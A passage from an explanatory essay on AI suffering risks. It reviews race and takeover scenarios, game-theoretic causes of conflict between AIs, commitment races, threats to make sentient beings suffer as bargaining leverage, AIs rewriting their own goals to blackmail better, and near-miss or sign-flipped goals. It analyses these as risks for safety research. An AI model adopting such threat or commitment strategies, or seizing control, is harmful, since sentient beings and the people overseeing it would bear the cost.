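| 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 33% | 17% | 50% |

With the original inputs, 60% of the futures that avoid catastrophe are multipolar, even though the leader is twice as likely to try for dominance as not. Most of these futures would be unipolar if an attempt at dominance had more than a 37.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, instead of 25%.

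The calculation also assumes that an attempt either ends in catastrophe or achieves its aim. But in one of the essay's stories, other nuclear powers discover that a state is secretly pursuing dominance and force it to join a multinational project. If a third of the attempts counted in the 17% ended this way, the unipolar figure would fall to 11% and the multipolar figure would rise to 31%.

The categories don't match the usual meaning of polarity either. The essay counts an AI takeover as a catastrophe whether one AI or several rule afterwards. The total probability of a unipolar outcome could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 75%, depending on how much of the 58% assigned to catastrophe would leave a single AI in charge. The essay also classes the outcome as multipolar when nuclear states jointly build one superintelligence that serves them all, but that outcome is unipolar if the AI can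 override every state.

A commenter objected that the essay seemed to assume a state would gain a decisive advantage before AI became an existential danger. The author answered that an AI takeover during the race was the most likely result, at 58%, and that a state would gain such an advantage only if it had both a large secret lead and a solution to alignment, which was unlikely.

### Eight scenarios from RAND

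Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, assign no probabilities. Writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation, they reviewed existing work, drafted scenarios, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. They sorted the results by how many actors compete to develop AGI and by who gains from it:

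| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI strengthens the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| AGI strengthens its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| AGI weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

RAND chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the fact that half of them have several developers is no evidence that the odds are even. The columns also describe only the race, not its result. In the first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. Defence keeps pace with attack, so there is no sudden military upset. But the United States and its allies restrict access to chips and use AGI faster, so their lead over China and Russia widens even though everyone started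 with similar technology.

Unlike Amadori and colleagues, Pavel and colleagues include futures in which states stop before they build AGI. Their Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario is closer to the geopolitical model's second outcome, because war ends development.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the world multipolar, because a state that tried to gain dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name that recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

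In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, successful sabotage would delay the leader and shorten the follower's lag, perhaps to nothing. The threat alone could also make a bid for dominance less attractive. But the follower must notice the bid in time, be able to do enough damage, and care enough to risk retaliation. For China, the last condition means expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a premise that IAPS says needs testing. A software explosion would be harder to detect because it needs no new data centre.

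Being able to see a rival's progress makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but in the geopolitical model it also leads a losing state to attack. The threatened sabotage and the attack may be the same physical act. Deterrence succeeds if the leader slows down when threatened, and war begins if it carries on and the follower strikes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a hopeful scenario in which mutual threats keep the leading nations at similar strength until they agree on a treaty, which AIs then enforce. Its author doubts that such a standoff would delay superintelligence by more than a few decades.

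In simulation games, people playing leaders have often behaved much as the race models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which the paper calls "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Losing blocs often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

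The games provide some evidence that people find it hard to cooperate under these pressures. They are much weaker evidence about how many powers would survive a real takeoff, because the designers set how fast AI improves and what it can do. The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk.

### Disasters without a measure of suffering

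All of this work is about extinction, war or control, and none of it estimates suffering. Armstrong and colleagues give every disaster the same value, 0, whether the AI leaves a lifeless planet or fills space with suffering minds. In their model, it would be a success if a cruel government got exactly the AI it wanted. The 58% figure in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* likewise combines extinction with loss of power. Estimating s-risk would require a separate probability of astronomical suffering given each outcome.

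How bad teams think a disaster would be also affects how they behave. Suppose teams in the 2013 model value a disaster at −1 instead of 0, because it might involve terrible suffering. If no team knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety doubles, up to the maximum of 1. For five teams with maximum enmity and μ at 2, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. Developers would take this extra care only if they believed such suffering was possible and cared about preventing it.

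## Two AI systems and a threat that is carried out

In a multipolar outcome, the surviving AIs can't override each other, and they may want incompatible things. A conflict between them could cause astronomical suffering even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer. For this to happen, very capable AIs would have to fail to reach a bargain that was better for all of them than fighting. The fight would also have to hurt beings that can suffer, not just destroy machinery.

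### The bargain that should prevent a fight

Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want resources worth 100 units. If they fight, A takes everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 20 units by fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Any split that gives A between 40 and 80 is therefore better for both of them than fighting. The range is 40 units wide because a fight would waste 40 units.

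The political scientist James Fearon worked this out for states. If A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, measured as fractions of the stake, then Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

The result assumes that the sides can divide the stake and don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Under these assumptions, greed can't explain a war between rational opponents, because however much each side wants to win, some division gives both of them more than they can expect from fighting. An explanation has to include something that stops them from agreeing on such a division.

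### Disagreement about who would win

The two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.3 and its own at 0.7. A then demands at least 60 and B demands at least 50, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

In general, the range disappears when the two estimates differ by more than the combined damage from fighting, as a share of the stake. In this example, that means a difference of more than 40 percentage points. But in a contest over the long-term future, the stake could be enormous compared with the damage from the war. If the stake were 10,000 and fighting still did 20 in damage to each side, a difference of more than 0.4 percentage points would be enough.

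Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason not to. A weak side gets a better deal if it seems strong, and a strong side may have a weapon that works only while it stays secret.

War can then result from a sensible gamble, as the political scientist Robert Powell explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A side that offers more is more likely to avoid war but keeps less if the other accepts. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak and would win with probability 0.4, and a 40% chance that A is strong and would win with probability 0.8. With the same stake and costs as before, a weak A accepts 20 and a strong A accepts 60. If B offers 60, it always avoids war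 and keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when A is weak and fights a war with an expected value of zero when A is strong, for an average of 48. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect mistaken estimates when AIs are involved. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, there are no past wars of this kind to learn from, and AIs can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. He was writing about a war between AIs and people. Two AIs with similar training would probably understand each other better than people understand either of them, but they too would have no past wars to learn from.

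### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two AIs that agree completely about the odds may still fight if they can't trust each other's promises. Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is a common cause of several kinds of war. The side gaining power can't bind itself to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones, so the other side may prefer to fight immediately.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 today but only 0.2 after B's next round of improvements. Suppose also that the resources yield 50 units before the shift and 50 after it. A can expect 40 units from fighting now. After the shift, A would be too weak to gain anything by fighting, so B could keep all of the second 50. But B can still avoid a fight now by giving A at least 40 of the first 50.

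If the shift comes so soon that only 10 units arrive before it, B can hand over at most 10 in time, and A would rather fight for 40. B would promise A a total of 60, since that would leave B with 40 instead of the 20 it can expect from a war, but A has no reason to believe the promise. A takeoff in which software doubles every few days would produce this kind of shift. B might also foresee A's attack and strike first, as Goldstein points out for AIs and people.

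Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as the right to write the goals of a successor AI. Fearon thought this could explain some wars, though not many. Powell argues that this is another problem of broken promises, because the sides could hold a lottery. A lottery with odds of 60 to 40 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than fighting. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result and can still expect 40 from a war.

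Keeping the peace may also use up a lot of resources. Suppose A and B agree to split the resources 60 to 40, but each has to spend 30 deterring the other for as long as both exist. A is left with 30 and B with 10. Both would do better by fighting once, as long as the winner could then disarm. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, and it could matter a great deal to AIs that expect to last millions of years.

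He also gives examples in which better information didn't bring peace. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them. In long civil wars, both sides usually understand each other's strength after a few years but keep fighting. So AIs that could read each other perfectly would have one less cause of war, but they might also discover a reason to fight.

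Mistakes can end an agreement that both sides want to keep. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an s-risk research group, lists punishment for an imagined violation among the causes of conflict. It cites the false alarm in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a nuclear launch was real. If two AIs had a 1% chance each year of starting a war by such a mistake, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 63%.

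### Commitment races

An AI that can bind itself can guarantee that it will keep a treaty, but it can just as easily bind itself to threats and demands. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

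The figures below are invented. Each AI can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 70 of the 100 units. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B flexible | B committed |
|---|---|---|
| A flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A committed | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If B sees that A has already committed, B's best option is to accept 30, so each wants to commit first. If neither can see what the other has done, committing is the better choice for an AI that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to have committed. If both put the chance at 40%, each expects 46 from committing and 42 from staying flexible, so both commit and end up with 10 each.

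Kokotajlo's main concern is that AIs will make commitments too hastily. An AI gains by committing before its rivals learn about it, so it may do so while it is still young and before it has thought carefully about the consequences. A person can rarely make an unbreakable vow, but an AI might make one by changing its own code. In one of his examples, two AIs each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is, and when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

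Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, credits Yudkowsky with a possible way to make aggressive commitments unprofitable, which is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If B considers 50 fair and A demands 60, B accepts with a probability just below 50/60, or about 83%. A can then expect slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more. But if A sincerely believes that 60 is fair and asks for it anyway, negotiations break down about 17% of the time.

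A forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligent AIs (ASIs) would not need to hurry, because an AI could avoid looking at its rival's commitments until it had chosen its own. The post also proposes a mild punishment. Each AI destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it meant to leave for the other, plus half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, they each end up with 47%, so a small misjudgement loses each of them little.

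However, the losses grow quickly when the demands are further apart. Under the same rule, two AIs that each demand 60% end up with 20%, and two that each demand 70% end up with nothing. The author expected superintelligent AIs to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this. In April 2025, the author updated the post to lower their confidence to 75%, and three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could gain by making an exception for rivals that had committed without knowing about the exception, so committing early and stubbornly might be an advantage after all.

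### Different standards of fairness

Two AIs may both want a fair agreement and still disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. In an uneven version, Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, while Stravinsky gives each of them 2.

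| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| They follow a coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who wants the highest total prefers Bach. One who wants to help the worse-off player prefers Stravinsky, and one who wants the highest product of the two average payoffs prefers the coin toss. All three rules treat the players impartially and have a long history in bargaining theory. Two AIs that follow different rules can get nothing even though both are trying to cooperate.

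Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents with LOLA, a learning method in which each agent takes account of how its behaviour changes what the other learns. To imitate products of different developers, they paired agents from separate training runs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, several of whose researchers worked on the study, reports that separately trained agents often did worse in the repeated concert game than both could have done. This didn't happen in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

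An idealised case shows why. If each training run settles on Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability, agents from the same run always make the same choice, but agents from different runs make different choices half the time. This halves the two players' average payoffs, from 3 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 0.75.

The study also included a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. They earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. An agent that aims for equality would let the one that benefits less take some extra coins alone as compensation. The study's tit-for-tat agents cooperate until they detect a violation and then punish it. If such an agent aims only for the highest total, it will treat the extra coins as cheating and punish a partner that takes them as fair compensation.

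Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow more than one standard of fairness and look for one that both sides accepted, which significantly increased cooperation. It couldn't remove the problem entirely, because an agent that accepts many standards is easy to exploit and one that accepts few will often fail to reach agreement. The agents were tiny by the standards of 2026. Modern AIs can discuss terms in ordinary language and learn from much of the same text, so they may find a common standard more easily. But the experiments suggest that an AI that cooperates well with its own copies may fail to cooperate with one from another company.

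### Preferences for harming others

The reasoning so far assumes that each AI cares only about its own share. A spiteful AI also gains from its rival's losses, so it has less reason to avoid fighting. Suppose that in the original example, A and B each value a one-unit loss to the other as much as a half-unit gain for themselves. The range of splits that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 40–80 to about 53–67. A difference of 14 percentage points in their estimates of the odds is then enough to start a war. If each values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, the range shrinks to a single point.

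Clifton thinks an AI that cares only about harming another is quite unlikely. Milder spite is easier to explain. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. Biologists have proposed similar explanations for the evolution of spite. An AI could also learn vengefulness from human examples, or become unforgiving and prefer endless punishment to a settlement it dislikes.

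This cause of conflict may be easier to remove than the others, because developers can change a training environment that rewards relative success but can't tell an AI in advance about every rival's commitments. It is also the only cause on the list that would normally count as a failure of alignment. Two AIs that faithfully served two governments could still fight over bluffs, broken promises or incompatible demands, as governments have often done.

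### From wasted resources to suffering

A failed bargain doesn't have to involve suffering. If two AIs wanted only to build lifeless machinery, they could destroy each other's factories for a thousand years, and the war would be wasteful but not an s-risk. But to pressure a rival, an AI must threaten something the rival values, and some AIs may value the welfare of sentient beings. A hostile AI could then threaten to make large numbers of such beings suffer. As DiGiovanni puts it, AIs may create disvalue as a tactic even though none of them wants it for its own sake.

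A successful threat is never carried out, because the target gives in. Bargaining fails, and the harm happens, when one AI has committed to carrying out its threats and the other has committed to never giving in. Each commitment may have been reasonable when the AI made it.

Some simple arithmetic suggests that refused threats could be common. Suppose A demands 30 units from B, and carrying out the threat would cost A 5. If *q* is the chance that B gives in, the threat pays when

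30*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/7.

If B gives in 20% of the time, A gains 2 units per threat on average, even though it has to carry out four threats in five. The fewer resources it takes to cause harm, the more often a threat can fail and still be worth making. If computers can run minds that suffer, an advanced AI might be able to cause enormous harm with a small part of its resources.

The calculation leaves out retaliation and the reactions of other AIs, which could make threats much less attractive. A firm policy of refusing threats also helps B, but only if A learns about it before committing to its threat. Once A has committed, B's refusal guarantees that A carries out the threat.

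AIs might also limit their conflicts by convention, as states have mostly done with nuclear weapons. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by showing restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein worries that AIs and humans would lack obvious stopping points, because AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare. A rule against targeting sentient beings might be an obvious stopping point for AIs that learned from human writing, but an AI that doesn't care about such beings would follow it only while it expected its rivals to.

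### Caring and uncaring AIs

An AI that doesn't care about suffering loses little by threatening to cause it, and an AI that does care is vulnerable to the threat. This suggests that a world with both kinds of AI could be worse than a world with only one kind.

Suppose A cares about suffering as much as B does, and carrying out A's threat would be as bad for each of them as losing 50 units. If B refuses, A now loses 55 units instead of 5, so A can expect to gain from the threat only if B is more than about 65% likely to give in. Two AIs that care about the same beings therefore have good reason to threaten something else. If neither AI cares about suffering, such threats are useless, because neither would give up anything to prevent the harm.

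However, caring AIs are safe from each other only if they care about the same beings. AIs loyal to different populations could threaten each other's populations, as human enemies have done throughout history.

The danger of a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs complicates Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that humanity would be safer with several AIs because one of them might take its side. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is. In nearly all of those cases, the aligned AIs also face misaligned rivals that could threaten what they value. If the AIs' alignment were perfectly correlated, there would be no mixtures, but this would also rule out a minority of aligned AIs protecting people.

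A caring AI can also do a lot of good in a mixed world. If an uncaring AI caused suffering as a by-product of its work and could avoid it by giving up one unit of resources, a caring AI could give it two units to do so. No AI would make that offer if they were all uncaring. A mixture is therefore very likely worse than a world in which every AI cares about the same beings, but it may be better or worse than one in which none of them cares. That depends on whether caring AIs prevent more suffering by trade than they attract through threats, and nobody has good evidence about either quantity.

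### Could capable AIs avoid conflict?

The most natural objection is that superintelligent AIs would be too clever to fight over something they could divide. They could negotiate in ways that human governments can't. Clifton suggests that two AIs might copy themselves and let each inspect the other's copy until it was satisfied about the other's strength and intentions. The copies could pass on only the information needed for a deal, so neither AI would have to expose its weaknesses.

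The two systems could make a treaty binding by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". In the original example, a successor that gave A's goals a weight of 60 and B's a weight of 40 would be better for both than fighting. It would also solve the problem of shifting power, because B could no longer break its promise after growing stronger. If the successor could override everyone else, the outcome would become unipolar.

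*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another possibility, that an AI might change its own goals to bargain better. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. An AI might remove a concern that made it easy to blackmail, or acquire a strong preference for keeping its promises. But changing its goals could also make it better at blackmailing others, for instance by giving it a real desire to carry out its threats. Goals can help in bargaining only if rivals can observe them at least in part.

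Clifton gives three reasons why AIs that could in principle avoid conflict might fail to do so:

- Designing a successor that others can inspect may take time, and an AI that spends this time while its rivals grow stronger could fall dangerously behind.
- Early AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they are able to inspect each other or build trustworthy successors.
- Very complex AIs may be impossible to summarise, so that the only way to learn how willing one is to fight would be to run expensive simulations of it.

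The first two problems arise during takeoff and are most serious when several AIs take off at about the same time. Their effects could be permanent if AIs made lasting commitments during that period. An AI whose rival had survived its first strike would have even less time to build trust.

Better inspection and stronger promises also don't ensure that demands are compatible. Game theorists have shown that an efficient agreement is always available to AIs that can make commitments and share information conditionally. But the AIs may not find it if each has to commit before it knows what the others have chosen. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which AIs whose first demands clash agree to settle the matter by a second procedure. This helps if they have chosen compatible fallbacks.

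Partial improvements could make matters worse. A more believable threat is more likely to succeed, so an AI has more reason to make one, and the total harm may rise unless targets nearly always give in. So it is unclear whether developers should try to make AIs better at binding themselves.

Developers could instead leave the whole problem to later, smarter AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but it thinks some of the work has to be done sooner. Early AIs may lock in bad commitments, and if alignment fails early, people will never have trustworthy AI advisers to hand the problem to.

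### Redirecting threats to harmless targets

If AIs can't avoid every threat, they might be able to make the threats harmless. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea of a surrogate goal at the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI that cares about preventing suffering also adopts a pointless goal, such as preventing anyone from pressing a certain harmless button. It treats a threat to press the button exactly as it would a threat to cause suffering. A hostile AI can then get the same concessions by threatening to press the button. If bargaining fails, the hostile AI presses the button and nobody suffers.

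A surrogate goal works only if the hostile AI believes the other AI holds it and expects to gain more by threatening it than by threatening to cause suffering. Suppose the hostile AI demands 30 units and either threat has a 30% chance of success. If the threat fails, it loses 5 units by causing suffering or 1 by pressing the button. It can therefore expect to gain 8.3 units by threatening to press the button and 5.5 by threatening to cause suffering. But if it thinks the other AI secretly cares less about the button and would give in only 15% of the time, the expected gain from the button threat falls below 4 units, and it will threaten to cause suffering instead.

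Another difficulty is that the threatener loses less by carrying out the new threat, so it can make threats that are less likely to succeed and still expect to gain. With a loss of 1 unit, a threat is worth making even if it succeeds only about 3% of the time, compared with 14% for a loss of 5. The AI with the button might therefore face many more threats and lose more resources than before. Someone concerned mainly with suffering might accept this, but a company or government building the AI might not.

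Oesterheld has since put surrogate goals into a more general framework called safe Pareto improvements. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. In this framework, the AIs start with default strategies, such as always carrying out threats and never giving in to them. They agree to a modified version of the conflict in which they behave as they would have by default, but the worst outcomes are less harmful. For example, if they would have reached a settlement, they still settle on the same terms, and if one would have caused suffering, it presses a button instead.

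The modified game is at least as good for both AIs however the bargaining would have gone, so they can accept it without predicting the outcome, even if they disagree about the odds or each other's intentions. This makes it useful against several causes of conflict.

This method works only under demanding conditions, though. The AIs must be transparent enough for each to check that the other will behave in the modified game as it would have in the original. If several possible improvements favour different sides, the AIs may have to bargain over which to adopt. An AI that wants its rival to suffer loses something when a harmless target replaces the real one, so it has no reason to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that misaligned AIs may lack the motivation to use such methods, and that nobody yet understands surrogate goals well enough to know how promising they are.

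### Rivals beyond Earth

A unipolar outcome on Earth would end conflict between Earth's AIs, but the winner might still meet AIs built by other civilisations, if any are within reach. It could also create rivals by settling space, because the distances between settlements could make coordination very difficult, as DiGiovanni notes. Clifton's concern about AIs too complex to summarise applies especially to such civilisations, which might be unable to verify each other's strength or intentions even with very advanced technology.

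Some theorists think that distant AIs could bargain without meeting, if each could predict the other's behaviour by simulating it. Kokotajlo considers this a particularly dangerous setting for commitment races, because an AI could face pressure to commit as soon as it began to think about what others might do. He isn't certain that such bargaining is possible. If it is, a single AI that shared human values could come into conflict with AIs across the universe that didn't share them, and Kokotajlo says we would then wish we had built one that cared only about paperclips.

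## One AI with indifferent or nearly right goals

An AI that controlled everything within reach would have no rivals, except perhaps in distant civilisations, but it could still cause astronomical suffering that nobody intended. It might create minds that are useful to it but suffer, or it might care about sentient beings but be wrong about what is good for them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), futures in which humans die out could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain. The AI's goals and methods would account for much of the difference.

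### Useful minds that suffer

The standard example of an indifferent AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is indifferent to suffering, but it may build other minds to do the enormous amount of work its goal requires. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that some of these minds might feel pain. Pain steers animals away from harm, and because it evolved, it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore give its robots or software agents something similar. Such workers are called suffering subroutines.

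The AI's workers might also have little happiness to offset their pain. In one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build strength, skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks might not want them to develop anything of their own, so it might leave out positive emotions. But the theory is about humans, and an artificial mind might work quite differently.

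Simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilisations are. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might be conscious and suffer as animals do in nature. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". DiGiovanni points out that removing the suffering would take effort and could make a simulation less accurate, so an AI might leave it in.

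Even a very small share of an AI's resources could be enough for an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A billionth of that is 10¹⁶, or roughly 100,000 times the number of people who have ever lived.

Nobody knows whether worker programs or simulated animals would be sentient. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that takes no care to avoid causing suffering will probably run many of them. Suffering may be rare if it requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

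An efficient system would probably also have no use for suffering. Evolution can only modify existing animals, while an engineer can start from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that "gradients of bliss", or different degrees of pleasure, could motivate a mind as well as suffering does.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from numerical rewards, gives this idea some support. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which strategy is best. A learner that gets −10 for a mistake and −2 for a success should therefore behave like one that gets 0 and 8. Negative rewards aren't necessary, though it is unclear whether they have anything to do with suffering.

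An AI would run detailed simulations only if they were worth the resources. *Open Research Questions*, an older list of topics from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes how accurate such simulations would need to be and how much of its resources an AI would spend on them. It also includes whether an AI would build things with animal-like robots or with nanotechnology, which might suffer less. Simulations may become less useful over time, because an AI that had simulated life on a million planets might learn little from a million more, but workers would remain useful as long as the AI had something to build or maintain.

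DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design workers that don't suffer. But a completely indifferent AI would choose the painless design only if it took no more resources than the alternative.

### Goals that are almost right

In a near miss, the AI's goals do refer to sentient beings. Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, *V*, and its makers tell it to maximise *V*. An error reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −*V* and brings about whatever people consider worst. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates have severe mental illnesses.

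MisconfiguredMinds would involve much less suffering per unit of resources than SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. This makes it an incidental s-risk. SignFlip is an agential s-risk because the AI causes suffering on purpose, even though no human wanted it to.

Tomasik considers SignFlip a toy example. Computer memory can correct random errors, and several teams could specify the goal independently to catch a programmer's mistake. But people sometimes say the opposite of what they mean. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked a colleague whether an email about Podesta's account was really from Google. The colleague replied that it was "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply helped hackers get into the account, while a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

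DiGiovanni reports that OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2019. It tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could. Testing would probably reveal such an obvious error. The error would be more dangerous if it arose later, for instance while an AI already in control was rewriting its own code. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals would have good reason to check for such errors.

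Other mistakes could be harder to notice. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that learns human values from people's current or past beliefs. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could put them ahead of preventing suffering.

The goal in MisconfiguredMinds also resembles one that some AI developers may hold. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a large fraction of the people involved in AI development favour maximising total wellbeing, or lean strongly that way. But companies don't necessarily build their employees' moral views into their products, and they mostly sell AIs that carry out customers' tasks.

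Caring about more kinds of beings can make a near miss worse. If people persuade an AI's makers to care about insects and the sign then flips, insects will suffer too. The same problem could arise in MisconfiguredMinds. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so simulating 28 cows might take as much computation as simulating one human. An AI that valued a cow at more than 1/28 of a human might therefore fill space with cows. A mistake about what makes cows happy would then cause more suffering, by the AI's own standards, than the same mistake about humans.

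### How likely is a near miss?

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so DiGiovanni expects that most ways of getting an AI's goals wrong would not make it want to cause suffering. But developers train AI models on human writing and human judgements, which could make near misses more common than if goals were chosen at random. Training on human writing can also pass on human vices. DiGiovanni mentions the vengeful tendencies that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023.

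The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish arise in language models. It treats these traits as parts of larger bundles, which may help predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. If bad traits come in bundles, a small error in training could have wide effects. However, an AI that is spiteful in conversation doesn't necessarily have a stable goal of causing harm, and it would need one to cause an s-risk of this kind.

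Near misses are not obviously worse than other outcomes. Tomasik suggests the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid simulating the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to doing so. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI would. Tomasik has no firm opinion, but he thinks SignFlip and similar cases, even if very unlikely, could still make near misses the greatest danger.

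He illustrates the problem with a rough calculation. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. Building a concern for suffering into an AI could at best remove that millionth, while reversing the sign of that concern would raise suffering to the maximum. The concern would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. This threshold depends on the guess about the default, and would rise to about 1% if the future would otherwise contain 1% of the possible suffering.

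Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the Center on Long-Term Risk as primarily concerned with suffering that AIs create deliberately when they come into conflict. The Center may still think near misses are at least as likely, because its priorities also depend on where research can help.

### When better alignment makes things worse

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. There would be almost no risk without any alignment research, because an AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, and no risk with perfect alignment research. Between these extremes, more research can raise or lower the risk.

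A simple model shows how this could affect total suffering. Suppose an aligned AI must care about sentient beings and also be right about what is good for them. Developers achieve the first with probability *a* and, if they do, achieve the second with the same probability. The AI is then indifferent with probability 1 − *a*, a near miss with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and aligned with probability *a*². The last two columns give the expected suffering, counting an indifferent AI as 1 and an aligned AI as 0. All the numbers are invented.

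| *a* | Indifferent | Near miss | Aligned | Suffering if a near miss is as bad as indifference | Suffering if it is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 64% | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.29 |

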